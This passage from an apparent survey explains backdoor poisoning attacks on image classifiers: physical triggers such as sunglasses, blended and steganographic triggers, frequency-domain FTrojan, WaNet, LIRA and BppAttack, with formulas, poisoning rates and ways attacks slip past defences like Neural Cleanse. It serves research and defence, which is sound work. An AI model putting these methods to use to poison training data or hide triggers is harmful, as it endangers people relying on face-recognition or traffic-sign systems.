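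*Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger test using 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with seven everyday objects as triggers. As in Chen and colleagues' work, the attacker supplies mislabelled photographs but has no control over training. The last column of the table shows a weaker attacker, who can supply photographs of only 10 of the 75 people in the dataset and tries to impersonate one of the other 65.

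| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 | VGG16, weaker attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% | 85% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 68% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | not tested |

The success rates in the first three columns appear to include photographs of the target person, since models without a backdoor scored about 10 percent. Including them has little effect on the high rates. The drop in clean accuracy on some models is a more serious qualification. On VGG16, clean accuracy stayed at 98 percent or above for every trigger except the earrings, but on DenseNet and ResNet50 several triggers reduced it from 99 or 100 percent to between 90 and 94 percent.

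Wenger and colleagues report that the attacker needs to poison 15 to 25 percent of the training data. Their training set had only about 430 clean photographs, so this amounts to roughly 75 to 145 poisoned ones. The share is far larger than in the earlier experiments, but the number is close to the 57 samples used by Chen and colleagues and the 75 used by Tsipras and colleagues.

The earrings failed because of where people wear them. Face-recognition models rely mainly on the middle of the face, and when Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the attack's success rate rose from 69 to 99 percent. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered it from 99 to 81 percent. An attacker therefore has to choose an object that sits in the area the model already relies on.

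Photographing people with the trigger takes effort, so Wenger and colleagues also tried digitally pasting sunglasses and bandanas into the training images. Real ones then activated the backdoor about as well as pasted ones. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) describes a lane-detection system in which real traffic cones likewise activated a backdoor planted with edited images.

Other work has found a larger gap between edited images and real objects. According to *BadDet+* (2026), Doan and colleagues found in 2024 that attacks trained with synthetic triggers transfer poorly to physical objects such as traffic signs. *Detector Collapse* (2024) reports that triggers with a fixed pattern became much less effective as distance and angle changed, in tests with cameras 1 to 5 metres from the trigger and at angles from 15 to 165 degrees. Wenger and colleagues probably found a smaller gap because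 their photographs were mostly well lit and taken from the front, while a car's camera captures a sign from constantly changing positions. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues likewise concludes that physical triggers can be highly effective but are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality.

Recent attacks deal with this by varying the trigger during training. *DETOUR* (2026) attacks object detectors using an ordinary mug as the trigger, shown at many positions, sizes and viewing angles. *BadCLIP++* (2026) describes physical tests of six attacks, including BadNets, on models that learn from images and text together. In these tests, the triggers were printed as stickers and put on fruit, dishes, food packages and other objects. Ordinary printers add problems such as uneven colours and blurred edges.

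### Why a conspicuous trigger can look innocent

A trigger can be easy to see without looking suspicious. A black-and-white pattern in the corner of a bird photograph looks out of place, but sunglasses on a face or a sticker on a traffic sign do not. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025) argues that attackers have to use innocuous objects, such as sunglasses or hats. A backdoor attacker can choose almost any object because training teaches the model to associate it with the target class. Earlier researchers trying to fool untampered models had to design special glasses for each wearer.

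Other people may activate a backdoor by accident if its trigger is an everyday object. If every pair of sunglasses activated it, the system's users would soon notice the errors. The test with other glasses by Chen and colleagues suggests that a backdoor can respond to one particular design, but anyone who wears that design could still activate it. Similarly, *FIGhost* (2025) points out that a sticker on a traffic sign affects every vehicle that passes, and that someone has to go back to remove it, which risks exposing the attacker. Its attack uses fluorescent ink instead.

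Even when the trigger is an innocent-looking object, the wrong label is still visible in the training data. This hardly matters in the original BadNets scenario, where the attacker trains the model and the user only tests the finished version. A developer who trains on data from others may notice the wrong labels, but a stranger's face labelled with another stranger's name is probably much harder to catch than a mislabelled animal, especially if the person is wearing sunglasses.

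## How can a trigger be hidden from someone inspecting the training images?

The sunglasses that Chen and colleagues pasted onto faces are easy to see in the training photographs. Their 2017 paper also describes Blended Injection, which makes the trigger so faint that a person checking the photographs is unlikely to notice it.

### Blending a pattern into the picture

As in the sunglasses attack, the attacker knows neither the model nor its training images and can only add a few samples. The trigger should also be hard to notice, even for someone who examines those samples. Chen and colleagues describe these as the weakest assumptions in the literature on poisoning, and they made the poisoned samples from face images kept out of the training set. But the attacker still chooses the labels and, to use the backdoor, has to edit the whole image that the model receives.

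Let $k$ be a pattern the same size as the picture $x$, and let $\alpha$ be a number between 0 and 1 that sets its strength. The poisoned image is

$$T(x) = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x.$$

If a pixel has the value $x = 100$ in the photograph and $k = 200$ in the pattern, blending them at a strength of $\alpha = 0.2$ gives 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120, while a strength of 0.02 gives 102. The pixel changes by $\alpha(k-x)$, which is at most 51 levels out of 255 at a strength of 0.2 and about 5 at 0.02. The change is largest where the pattern and photograph differ most, so a white pattern shows up more on a dark background than on a light one.

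Chen and colleagues tried a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise as triggers. At a strength of 0.2, the cartoon was clearly visible, like a watermark, but the noise was hard to notice. The table gives the attack success rates with 115 poisoned samples.

| Pattern | Strength in training | Success at test strength 0.1 | Success at 0.2 | Success at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 37.3% | 83.0% | not reported |
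| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 24.2% | 75.4% | not reported |
| Random noise | 0.1 | 3.4% | 38.5% | 68.9% |
| Random noise | 0.2 | 1.8% | 53.7% | 97.4% |

Clean accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the unpoisoned model's 97.8 percent. The 115 poisoned samples are about 0.02 percent of the dataset, so a reviewer who checks images at random would rarely see one. But they show many different people, all labelled with one person's name. If that person had an average number of photographs, the poisoned samples would make up about a fifth of the images with that label, and a reviewer who compared them could see that the faces do not match.

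Another of their attacks has no pattern to hide, because the trigger is a single photograph of one person. The attacker makes five copies of it with slight random noise and labels them as someone else. In ten trials, the model always gave the attacker's label for that photograph and for new noisy copies of it. This attack needs far fewer samples, but the backdoor responds only to pictures very similar to the original photograph.

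### Faint in training, strong in use

The highest success rates in the table come from triggers that were stronger in testing than in training. When the noise pattern had a strength of 0.2 in both, the attack worked 53.7 percent of the time. The rate reached 97.4 percent only when Chen and colleagues raised the test strength to 0.5.

Logistic regression shows why a model trained on a faint trigger can respond to a strong one. With the same pixel weights $w_{c,j}$ as before, blending changes the score of class $c$ by

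$$s_c(T(x)) - s_c(x) = \alpha \sum_j w_{c,j}\,(k_j - x_j),$$

so doubling the strength doubles the effect. Deep networks are not linear, but Chen and colleagues also found that the success rate rose with the test strength. When they gave the poisoned models the pattern alone, the models always chose the target class.

Their Blended Accessory Injection attack takes advantage of this by blending only the opaque parts of a pair of glasses into the face. The glasses have a strength of 0.2 in the training images and 1 during the attack, which is equivalent to wearing them. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned samples gave a success rate above 90 percent. With large black-framed glasses, the same number gave only 7.25 percent, perhaps because the frames cover less of the area around the eyes. Every pair they tried passed 90 percent with 577 samples.

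In the test with real glasses, blending did not hide the trigger completely. The attack also needed 20 ordinary training photographs of people wearing the glasses, in which the trigger was fully visible.

Hiding the trigger only in training makes sense if nobody checks the pictures that the finished model receives. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) considers the reverse case. The attacker is an online service that trains the model for a customer. The customer need not see the poisoned training set, but the customer's administrators may look at suspicious pictures submitted to the finished model, so the trigger has to be faint in those pictures.

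### Small changes across the whole image

An attacker can hide a trigger by adding a small fixed pattern $\delta$ to every poisoned image, which turns an image $x$ into $T(x) = x + \delta$. *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation* (2018) describes a pattern that brightens one pixel in every two-by-two square by at most 6 or 10 levels. Li and colleagues write in *Deep Learning Backdoors* that pre-trained models have difficulty learning such a pattern, and that the method is therefore practical only for an attacker who can poison a large part of the dataset before training. *Dispersed Pixel Perturbation-based Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger for Image Classifier Models* (2022) reports success rates of up to 96.49 percent with small changes scattered over the image.

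An attacker with a copy of the model can design a pattern that it learns more easily. In one of the two attacks in the 2019 paper, Li and colleagues start from random noise $\delta_0$ and pick a neuron near the end of the network that strongly raises the target class's score. If $A(\delta)$ is the neuron's activation when the input is $\delta$, they look for the pattern that minimises

$$\theta\,\lVert A(\delta) - c\,A(\delta_0)\rVert_2 + \lambda\,\lVert\delta\rVert_p.$$

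With $c = 10$, the first term pushes the neuron towards ten times its original activation, and the second keeps the pattern small. The weights $\theta$ and $\lambda$ set the balance between the two terms. The size $\lVert\delta\rVert_p$ can be the number of changed pixels ($L_0$), the square root of the sum of the squared changes ($L_2$) or the largest single change ($L_\infty$). Patterns with a small $L_2$ size succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but German traffic signs required larger ones. Patterns restricted to a few pixels were easier for the network to learn but easier for people to see.

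### Hiding text in the lowest bits

The other attack in that paper uses steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary file. The attacker converts a text into binary digits, or bits, and writes them in order into the lowest bits of the image's pixel values. For example, 142 is 10001110 in binary, and replacing the final 0 with a 1 gives 143.

The trigger was the word "Apple" repeated 100 times, which is 500 characters or 4,000 bits. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so the text fills the last bit of every value, and the remaining 928 bits go into second-to-last bits. No value changes by more than 3. Because every poisoned image contains the same text in the same places, the network can learn the bit pattern.

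A longer text is easier to learn but changes more of the image. The model needed 300 passes through the training data to learn a 200-character text, but only 11 for 600 characters. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues poisoned 4 percent of the images in one class, about 200 images or 0.4 percent of the training set, and reached a success rate of 96.6 percent for that class. For three pairs of traffic-sign classes, the rates ranged from 92.6 to 98.9 percent. When they changed the labels but left out the text, at most 2 percent of the test images received the target label, so the network was responding to the hidden bits.

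To get these results, the attacker retrained an existing model and chose the training settings, so the attack was not poison-only. Triggers this small are also easy to destroy. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) reports that compression and noise can disable almost all invisible triggers, so a developer who compresses the images may unknowingly stop the attack.

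### A different trigger for every image

In the attacks described so far, each poisoned image contains the same pattern or text. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses a neural network to make a different pattern for each image, mainly to defeat defences that look for a common trigger. The attacker can poison training data but knows nothing about the model or training procedure.

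The attacker trains two networks together, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image and a short text, such as the name of the target class, and returns a slightly altered image from which the decoder learns to recover the text. Training penalises both visible changes to the image and errors in the recovered text, so the encoder learns to hide the text with subtle changes adapted to each image. The attacker runs some training images through the encoder, relabels them as the target class and gives them to the developer. To activate the backdoor, the attacker runs a new image through the same encoder.

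With 10 percent of the training set poisoned, the attack's success rate was 99.5 percent on 200 classes of ImageNet photographs and 100 percent on a set of celebrity faces. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. An encoder trained on the faces worked almost as well on the ImageNet photographs, and vice versa, so the attacker does not need the victim's data to train one. When Li and colleagues added the noise made for one ImageNet picture to another, the success rate dropped to 23.3 percent. On faces it was still 98.1 percent, possibly because similar faces produce similar noise.

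The changed labels would be hard to hide at a poisoning rate of 10 percent. The ImageNet selection has 100,000 training images, 500 per class, so relabelling 10 percent of them adds about 10,000 images to a class that should have 500. Roughly 95 percent of the images in that class would then be poisoned. Even at a rate of 2 percent, which was enough for a success rate above 95 percent, about 80 percent of the class would be poisoned. A developer would find the problem by counting the images in each class, without having to look at them.

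### Triggers built from frequencies

A picture can also be described as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe broad areas of colour, while high frequencies describe edges and fine detail, where people are less likely to notice small changes. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, use this for an attack called FTrojan:

1. Convert the picture from red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour channels, because the eye is less sensitive to changes in colour.
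2. Divide the colour channels into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and calculate the strength of each wave pattern in each block.
3. Add a fixed amount to one medium-frequency and one high-frequency pattern.
4. Convert the result back into an ordinary picture and label it as the target class.

Adding an amount $m$ to the wave pattern with frequencies $(k_1, k_2)$ changes the pixel at position $(n_1, n_2)$ in a block of width $N$ by

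$$m\cdot\frac{2}{N}\cos\frac{\pi(2n_1+1)k_1}{2N}\cos\frac{\pi(2n_2+1)k_2}{2N}.$$

For small images, Wang and colleagues set $m$ to 30. With $N = 32$, one wave pattern changes a colour channel by at most 30 × 2/32, or about 1.9 levels. The changes are the same for every image, so FTrojan is in effect another small fixed pattern, chosen by frequency, that the attacker can calculate once and add directly to the pixels.

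Wang and colleagues poisoned 5 percent of the training set and reached success rates between 99.25 and 99.97 percent on five datasets. Their text gives an average of 98.78 percent, which is lower than any of the individual results for the same version of the attack. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.1 percent was enough for a high success rate. The trigger includes a medium frequency as a precaution, because blurring an image removes high frequencies first.

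A program may still detect a trigger that people cannot see. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) found that many triggers leave unusual high-frequency traces, which a detector recognised 98.5 percent of the time on average. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) reports that FTrojan's trigger also shows up in the image's frequencies. Smoothing a trigger to remove these traces can make it visible in the image itself, as *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) notes of one such design.

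### How researchers measure invisibility

The simplest measures compare the clean and poisoned images pixel by pixel. Besides the $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ sizes, many papers report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), $10\log_{10}(255^2/\text{MSE})$, where MSE is the average squared change in pixel value. A higher PSNR means a smaller change.

These numbers can contradict what people see. Li and colleagues compared their sample-specific attack with BadNets and a blended attack on ImageNet:

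| Attack | PSNR | Largest change to a pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 25.6 | 235.6 |
| Blended | 45.8 | 23.4 |
| Sample-specific | 27.2 | 83.2 |

The blended attack has by far the best scores, but Li and colleagues describe its trigger as still quite obvious, especially on dark backgrounds, and the images from their own attack as natural. The blended trigger is a white square with a cross-line, added at 10 percent strength and covering less than 1 percent of the picture. PSNR averages over all the pixels, so the many unchanged ones keep the score high, but a person can easily spot a pale square in a dark corner. These descriptions come from researchers judging their own attack, not from a test with independent viewers.

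The structural similarity index (SSIM) tries to come closer to human vision. It divides the two images into $m$ blocks and compares the brightness $L$, contrast $C$ and structure $S$ of each pair of blocks. In its simplest form,

$$\text{SSIM}(x,x') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(x_i,x'_i)\,C(x_i,x'_i)\,S(x_i,x'_i),$$

where identical images score 1. Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) instead runs both images through a trained network and measures how far apart their internal representations are. Identical images score 0.

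Neither SSIM nor LPIPS has a score at which a trigger becomes invisible. Wang and colleagues report an SSIM of 0.941 for a plainly visible white four-by-four-pixel block on CIFAR-10. Their own trigger scores only 0.727 on ImageNet, although they call it nearly invisible. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* counts any SSIM above 0.49 as high, a threshold that the visible BadNets patch passes. The two measures can also rank attacks differently. In one comparison in *An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024), one attack has a better SSIM than another (0.9994 against 0.9906) but a worse LPIPS (0.0688 against 0.0479).

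Asking people is more direct, but the result depends on the task they are given. In *Sneaky Spikes* (2023), participants tried to pick out one poisoned image from among three clean ones, and only 4 percent found the best-hidden trigger. Random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time, so something about the clean images may have misled them. Their answers agreed with SSIM, but the images came from recordings of hand gestures made with a motion-sensitive camera, so the agreement may not extend to photographs. *Versatile Backdoor Attack* describes a study that mixed 10 poisoned images with 10 clean ones. The paper's own trigger is a visible object, such as a harness, and participants had to tell images edited to include it from photographs that already contained it. For that trigger, the study tested whether the edits looked plausible, not whether people could see the object.

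### Which hidden triggers are easiest to learn?

In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020), Truong, Jones and colleagues compared faint patterns with small opaque squares under the same conditions. One faint pattern was a sine wave at 10 percent strength. The other, at 50 percent, was built from kinds of variation that are rare in the dataset. They chose these strengths by eye, as the highest at which the change was not yet completely apparent. They replaced 10 percent of the target class with poisoned images and retrained three pre-trained networks. On photographs of flowers, the squares were the most effective triggers, whether their position was fixed or random. On CIFAR-10, the sine wave and the fixed square were the most effective, so a faint trigger is not always harder to learn than a visible one.

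The effect of pre-training also depends on the trigger pattern. When Chen and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a face-recognition network, the Hello Kitty attack needed 1,154 samples to reach a 92.7 percent success rate, while the noise pattern reached 99.86 percent with only 11.

The frequency of a trigger that covers the whole image matters much as position does for a localized one. Wang and colleagues found that one low-frequency trigger succeeded only 13.7 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, while a high-frequency one of the same strength succeeded 99.9 percent of the time. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, so a small addition there is probably hard for the classifier to detect.

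Abad and colleagues, who had found that the size of a visible patch mattered more than the number of poisoned images, also tested the sample-specific attack on the same pre-trained networks. With 0.5 percent of the training set poisoned, its success rate was at most 50 percent, and with 2 percent it reached 90 percent, compared with 99 percent for BadNets. WaNet, which bends the image slightly instead of adding a pattern, reached only 59 percent. Abad and colleagues did not vary the strength of their triggers.

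## Which invisible attacks need control of the training itself?

In some of the attacks with the best-hidden triggers, the attacker trains the model, as in BadNets, and only has to hide the trigger from people who check the finished model's inputs. An invisible trigger is most obviously useful when the attacker instead supplies data to a developer who might look at it.

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) and *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) both assume an attacker with "total control over the training process". *BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) assumes "full control of datasets, training process, and model implementation". *LIRA* (Doan, Lao and colleagues, 2021) gives the attacker "full access to the victim model, including both structures and parameters". It describes this as the threat model of earlier work and mistakenly includes the blending attack by Chen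 and colleagues, whose attacker only supplies data.

An attack may not use every power that its threat model allows, so the method matters as much as the stated assumptions.

### A different trigger for each image, which works on no other

If every poisoned image carries the same trigger, a defender can search for a single pattern that sends all images to one class. Nguyen and Tran wanted to make this search fail. In their 2020 attack, usually called Input-Aware, a small neural network $g$, the generator, looks at an image $x$ and produces a trigger for it. The trigger consists of a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, whose values set how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

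$$T(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot p,$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, the program does one of the following at random:

- with probability 0.1, it adds the image's own trigger and changes the label to the target class
- with probability 0.1, it adds a trigger made for some other image $x'$ and keeps the label $y$
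- otherwise, it leaves the image and label alone.

Training on mismatched triggers, which Nguyen and Tran call the cross-trigger mode, teaches the classifier to check whether the trigger belongs to the image. This is impossible if the generator gives every image the same pattern, so they add a diversity loss:

$$L_{\text{div}} = \frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert}{\lVert g(x)-g(x')\rVert}.$$

The loss is large when two different images receive similar triggers.

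In tests on CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked as well without the cross-trigger mode, but a trigger made for one image also worked on almost any other. Without the diversity loss, the generator produced one pattern for all images. The classifier then had to give two different answers to the same input, and its accuracy stayed at 10 percent, no better than guessing. Removing both parts produced an ordinary BadNets model.

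The complete attack succeeded on 99.32 percent of triggered CIFAR-10 images. When Nguyen and Tran added a trigger meant for a different image, the model still gave the correct class 88.16 percent of the time, compared with 94.65 percent for clean images. A mismatched trigger therefore causes some errors but rarely activates the backdoor.

This method uses the attacker's control of training to train the trigger generator alongside the classifier for about 600 passes through the data. Each update depends on how the current classifier responds to the generator's triggers. An attacker without control of training could try training the generator with a surrogate classifier and giving the resulting images to the developer, but Nguyen and Tran do not test this.

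Input-Aware is better described as a refinement of BadNets than as an invisible attack. Nguyen and Tran call their trigger patterns "unnatural" and leave making them imperceptible to future work. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) list the trigger as visible in *BackdoorBench*, a software toolkit and set of experiments for comparing backdoor attacks and defences. They add that nothing in the attack's training limits how far a triggered image may differ from the original. The attack is also harder to use because each trigger must match its image. The attacker needs the picture before making the trigger, so a sticker prepared in advance would probably not work.

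### Bending the picture

WaNet adds nothing to the picture. It moves the existing contents by tiny amounts, which people are bad at noticing. The attacker creates a warping field $M$, a list of how far to shift each pixel, as follows:

1. Place a grid of $k \times k$ points over the image and choose a random horizontal and vertical shift for each.
2. Rescale the shifts so that their average size is $s$.
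3. Interpolate smoothly between the points to get a shift for every pixel.
4. Limit the shifts so that no pixel takes its colour from outside the picture.

Each pixel in the new image takes its colour from the shifted position in the old one. Nguyen and Tran used $k=4$ and $s=0.5$, which they describe as an average shift of half a pixel. They found the effect almost invisible for $k$ below 6 and $s$ below 0.75. The attacker uses the same field for every image, during and after training.

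Warping some training images and relabelling them was enough to plant the backdoor, with clean accuracy and attack success similar to the final method's. But the model had learned small pixel-level traces left by the warping, not the warp itself. Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for an unusually small pattern that makes the model assign any image to one class, found those traces and flagged the model.

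Nguyen and Tran therefore added a "noise mode", in which the program warps an image with a randomly altered field and keeps the correct label. If $W(x,M)$ is the image warped by $M$, $R$ is a random field and $t$ is the target class, each training pair becomes

$$
(x,y)\mapsto
\begin{cases}
(W(x,M),\,t) & \text{with probability } 0.1,\\
(W(x,M+R),\,y) & \text{with probability } 0.2,\\
(x,y) & \text{with probability } 0.7.
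\end{cases}
$$

All warped images contain similar pixel-level traces, so the traces no longer predict the target class and the model has to recognise the particular warp. With noise mode, WaNet passed the Neural Cleanse test on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, the model classified 93.55 percent of randomly warped images correctly, only slightly below its accuracy on clean images. The choice of field made little difference to the attack success rate, which averaged 99.40 percent across eight models trained with different random fields, with a standard deviation of 0.21 points.

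The trigger also survived being photographed. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and took pictures of them with a phone. The attack worked on 96 percent of the warped images, and the model classified 98 percent of the clean ones correctly.

Despite WaNet's stated threat model, its noise mode changes only images and labels. The loss function and the rest of the training procedure are ordinary, so someone who only supplies data could submit the same mixture. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) considers only attackers who can modify the dataset and nothing else. It includes WaNet but excludes Input-Aware because that attack needs more than control of the dataset.

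Such a supplier would need access to a lot of data. At the rates Nguyen and Tran used, the attacker alters 30 percent of the training set, or 15,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. If the relabelled images come evenly from all ten classes, the target class grows from 5,000 to about 9,500 images, which a developer could notice by counting the images in each class. The warped images that keep their correct labels also leave fewer unaltered images to train on. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports that, in tests of its defence, clean accuracy fell once the share of relabelled WaNet images passed 30 percent. At 50 percent, only 30 percent of the training images were unaltered.

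A weaker version of WaNet without noise mode would alter only a tenth of the images, but Neural Cleanse would probably detect it. Even a mixture of images that works on one network may not work on every victim's, since WaNet did poorly on Abad and colleagues' pre-trained networks.

### Learning the trigger and the classifier together

The warp in WaNet is random, so it is unlikely to be the faintest change that would work. LIRA instead searches for a faint trigger while training the classifier to respond to it. Its generator $g_\xi$, with weights $\xi$, produces a small amount of noise for each image:

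$$T_\xi(x) = x + g_\xi(x), \qquad \lVert g_\xi(x)\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

No pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. The classifier's weights $\theta$ have to work for clean and triggered images, while the generator only has to make the attack succeed. With $\ell$ for the loss between the classifier's output and a label, the problem is

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \left[\alpha\,\ell(f_\theta(x_i),y_i)+\beta\,\ell(f_\theta(T_{\xi^*}(x_i)),t)\right],$$

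$$\text{where}\quad \xi^*=\arg\min_\xi\sum_i \ell(f_\theta(T_\xi(x_i)),t).$$

Doan and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.5, giving clean and triggered images equal weight. The best trigger depends on the classifier and the best classifier depends on the trigger, so the program alternates between them:

1. Train the classifier for one pass on clean images and on triggered images from the current generator. Meanwhile, train a copy of the generator to fool the changing classifier.
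2. Replace the generator with the improved copy, and repeat for 50 passes.
3. Freeze the generator and continue training only the classifier.

The generator finds faint patterns that already push the classifier towards the target class, and the classifier then learns to respond to them more strongly. Updating both at every step can make training slow or leave it stuck, so the program updates the generator only once per pass. The final stage is necessary because alternating training alone left clean accuracy below that of a normal model on every dataset except MNIST.

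With $\epsilon = 0.005$, the attack succeeded on essentially all triggered images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this changes each value by at most 1.3 levels on the usual 0–255 scale. Doan and colleagues found no significant difference in performance for $\epsilon$ from 0.001 to 0.1. At 0.001, however, the largest change is about a quarter of a level, and saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would round it away. An attacker using a trigger that faint would have to feed unrounded pixel values directly to the model.

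Like Input-Aware, LIRA needs control of training because its generator learns from the classifier as the classifier changes. Input-Aware and *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* had both trained a trigger generator jointly with the target classifier in 2020, although Doan and colleagues believed LIRA was the first work to do so. LIRA added a strict limit on visible change. Its results may be hard to reproduce, since *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a large comparison of defences, left LIRA out because of "poor performance" in initial experiments.

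### Reducing the number of colours

BppAttack needs no generator. It reduces the number of brightness levels in each colour channel, usually from 256 (8 bits) to 32 (5 bits), by rounding each value to the nearest remaining level:

$$T(x)=\frac{255}{31}\,\text{round}\!\left(\frac{31x}{255}\right).$$

A value of 100 becomes about 99, and no value changes by more than about 4. Rounding can leave visible bands in smooth areas such as the sky, so the attack also uses dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours.

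Wang and colleagues found that such small changes were hard for a model to learn with the usual loss function. They therefore used contrastive training, which teaches a network to place some pairs of images close together in feature space and others far apart. As negative examples, they used adversarial examples, which are ordinary images altered to push them towards the target class, so that the model learns not to treat other small disturbances as the trigger.

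Neural Cleanse flagged a CIFAR-10 model trained on the same trigger in the ordinary way, but not the model trained with the paper's own procedure. The special training therefore helped the model avoid detection. The paper does not give the ordinary model's attack success rate, so we can't tell how much the special training helped to plant the backdoor.

### Accuracy and visibility

The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate, both in percent, when the attacker aims to have all triggered images classified as one class. GTSRB contains images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, divided in these experiments into eight classes by make-up, smile and whether the mouth is open.

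| Dataset | Input-Aware | WaNet | LIRA | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54 / 99.54 | 99.52 / 99.86 | 99 / 100 | 99.36 / 99.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65 / 99.32 | 94.15 / 99.55 | 94 / 100 | 94.54 / 99.91 |
| GTSRB | 99.27 / 99.84 | 98.97 / 98.78 | 99 / 100 | 99.25 / 99.96 |
| CelebA | not tested | 78.99 / 99.33 | not tested | 79.06 / 99.99 |
| TinyImageNet | not tested | 57 / 99 | 58 / 100 | not tested |

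The TinyImageNet result for WaNet comes from Doan and colleagues. Models that Wang and colleagues trained without a backdoor had clean accuracies of 99.67, 94.88, 99.31 and 79.14 percent on the first four datasets, so the attacks lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The attacks differ more in how well they deceive people. To test WaNet, Nguyen and Tran explained how the attack worked to 40 people, then showed them 25 traffic-sign images mixed with triggered versions of the same images and asked which were genuine. Participants mistook 8.7 percent of images with a visible patch for genuine ones, compared with 1.4 percent of blended images and 38.6 percent of WaNet images. Guessing would give 50 percent. Participants spotted some warped signs because a circle was not quite round or an edge was slightly curved.

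Wang and colleagues repeated the test and measured 42.0 percent for WaNet and 50.7 percent for BppAttack. In Doan and colleagues' version, participants accepted 60.8 percent of LIRA's triggered images but also rejected 40 percent of the genuine ones, so overall they were guessing. Doan and colleagues' figures for the older attacks exactly match those in *WaNet*, which suggests that the team reused those figures and tested only LIRA on new participants.

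WaNet, LIRA and BppAttack are much less visible than BadNets, but they do not assume a weaker attacker. The BadNets trainer had to use the architecture the customer chose, whereas the BppAttack trainer also controls how the model is built.

### How BackdoorBench divides the attacks

Wu and colleagues record access and visibility separately for the 16 attacks in their toolkit. Their "data poisoning" attacks correspond to poison-only attacks, and their "training controllable" attacks correspond to training-control attacks.

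| | Data poisoning | Training controllable |
|---|---|---|
| Visible trigger | 2 attacks, including BadNets | 3 attacks, including Input-Aware |
| Invisible trigger | 7 attacks, including Blended and FTrojan | 4 attacks: WaNet, LIRA, BppAttack and PoisonInk |

More than a third of the invisible attacks are training-control attacks. The toolkit lists BadNets under data poisoning, although *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* uses it as its example of an attacker who controls training. All four clean-label attacks in the toolkit are also data-poisoning attacks, which makes sense because an attacker who trains the model doesn't need to make the labels look right.

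The division between attacks that need control of training and those that don't follows the papers' stated threat models more closely than the access their methods use. According to Wu and colleagues, control of training lets the attacker learn the trigger and the model's weights jointly, and they give WaNet and BppAttack as examples. But WaNet's trigger is a fixed random warp, and BppAttack's is a fixed rounding rule. Of the attacks described here, only Input-Aware and LIRA learn the trigger alongside the classifier. BppAttack does change the training procedure, while WaNet changes only the training data.

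Wu and colleagues compare attack success across networks, grouping the attacks by whether the trigger changes with the image. With 1 percent of the training set poisoned, WaNet, BppAttack and the sample-specific attack by Li and colleagues generally did worse on VGG-19, an older network, than on newer ones. BadNets did especially well on VGG-19. The sample-specific attack is poison-only, so this weakness seems to depend on the kind of trigger and not on the attacker's access.

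### What control of training adds

The clearest benefit of controlling training is that the attacker can make the backdoor respond only to the intended trigger. A model trained only on triggered and clean images may respond to anything that resembles the trigger, as the first version of WaNet did. Adding correctly labeled images with similar but wrong triggers narrows the response to one warp, or to the trigger that belongs to one image. An attacker who only supplies data can include such images too, but has to get many more altered images into the training set.

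Precision also makes the backdoor harder to detect, because a defender searching for a trigger is less likely to find a pattern that works. This advantage depends on the defence. The defence in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) reduced WaNet's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.62 to 10.80 percent, and Input-Aware's from 99.20 to 9.58 percent. Blended, a poison-only attack, held up best across datasets and defences in Wu and colleagues' tests.

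Finally, an attacker who trains the model can make it sensitive to changes that it might otherwise fail to learn. The best example is LIRA's trigger, which changes each pixel value by about one level. But FTrojan's trigger is also very faint and works with poisoned data alone, so the attacker does not always need to control training.

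## How can a backdoor be learned when every label is correct?

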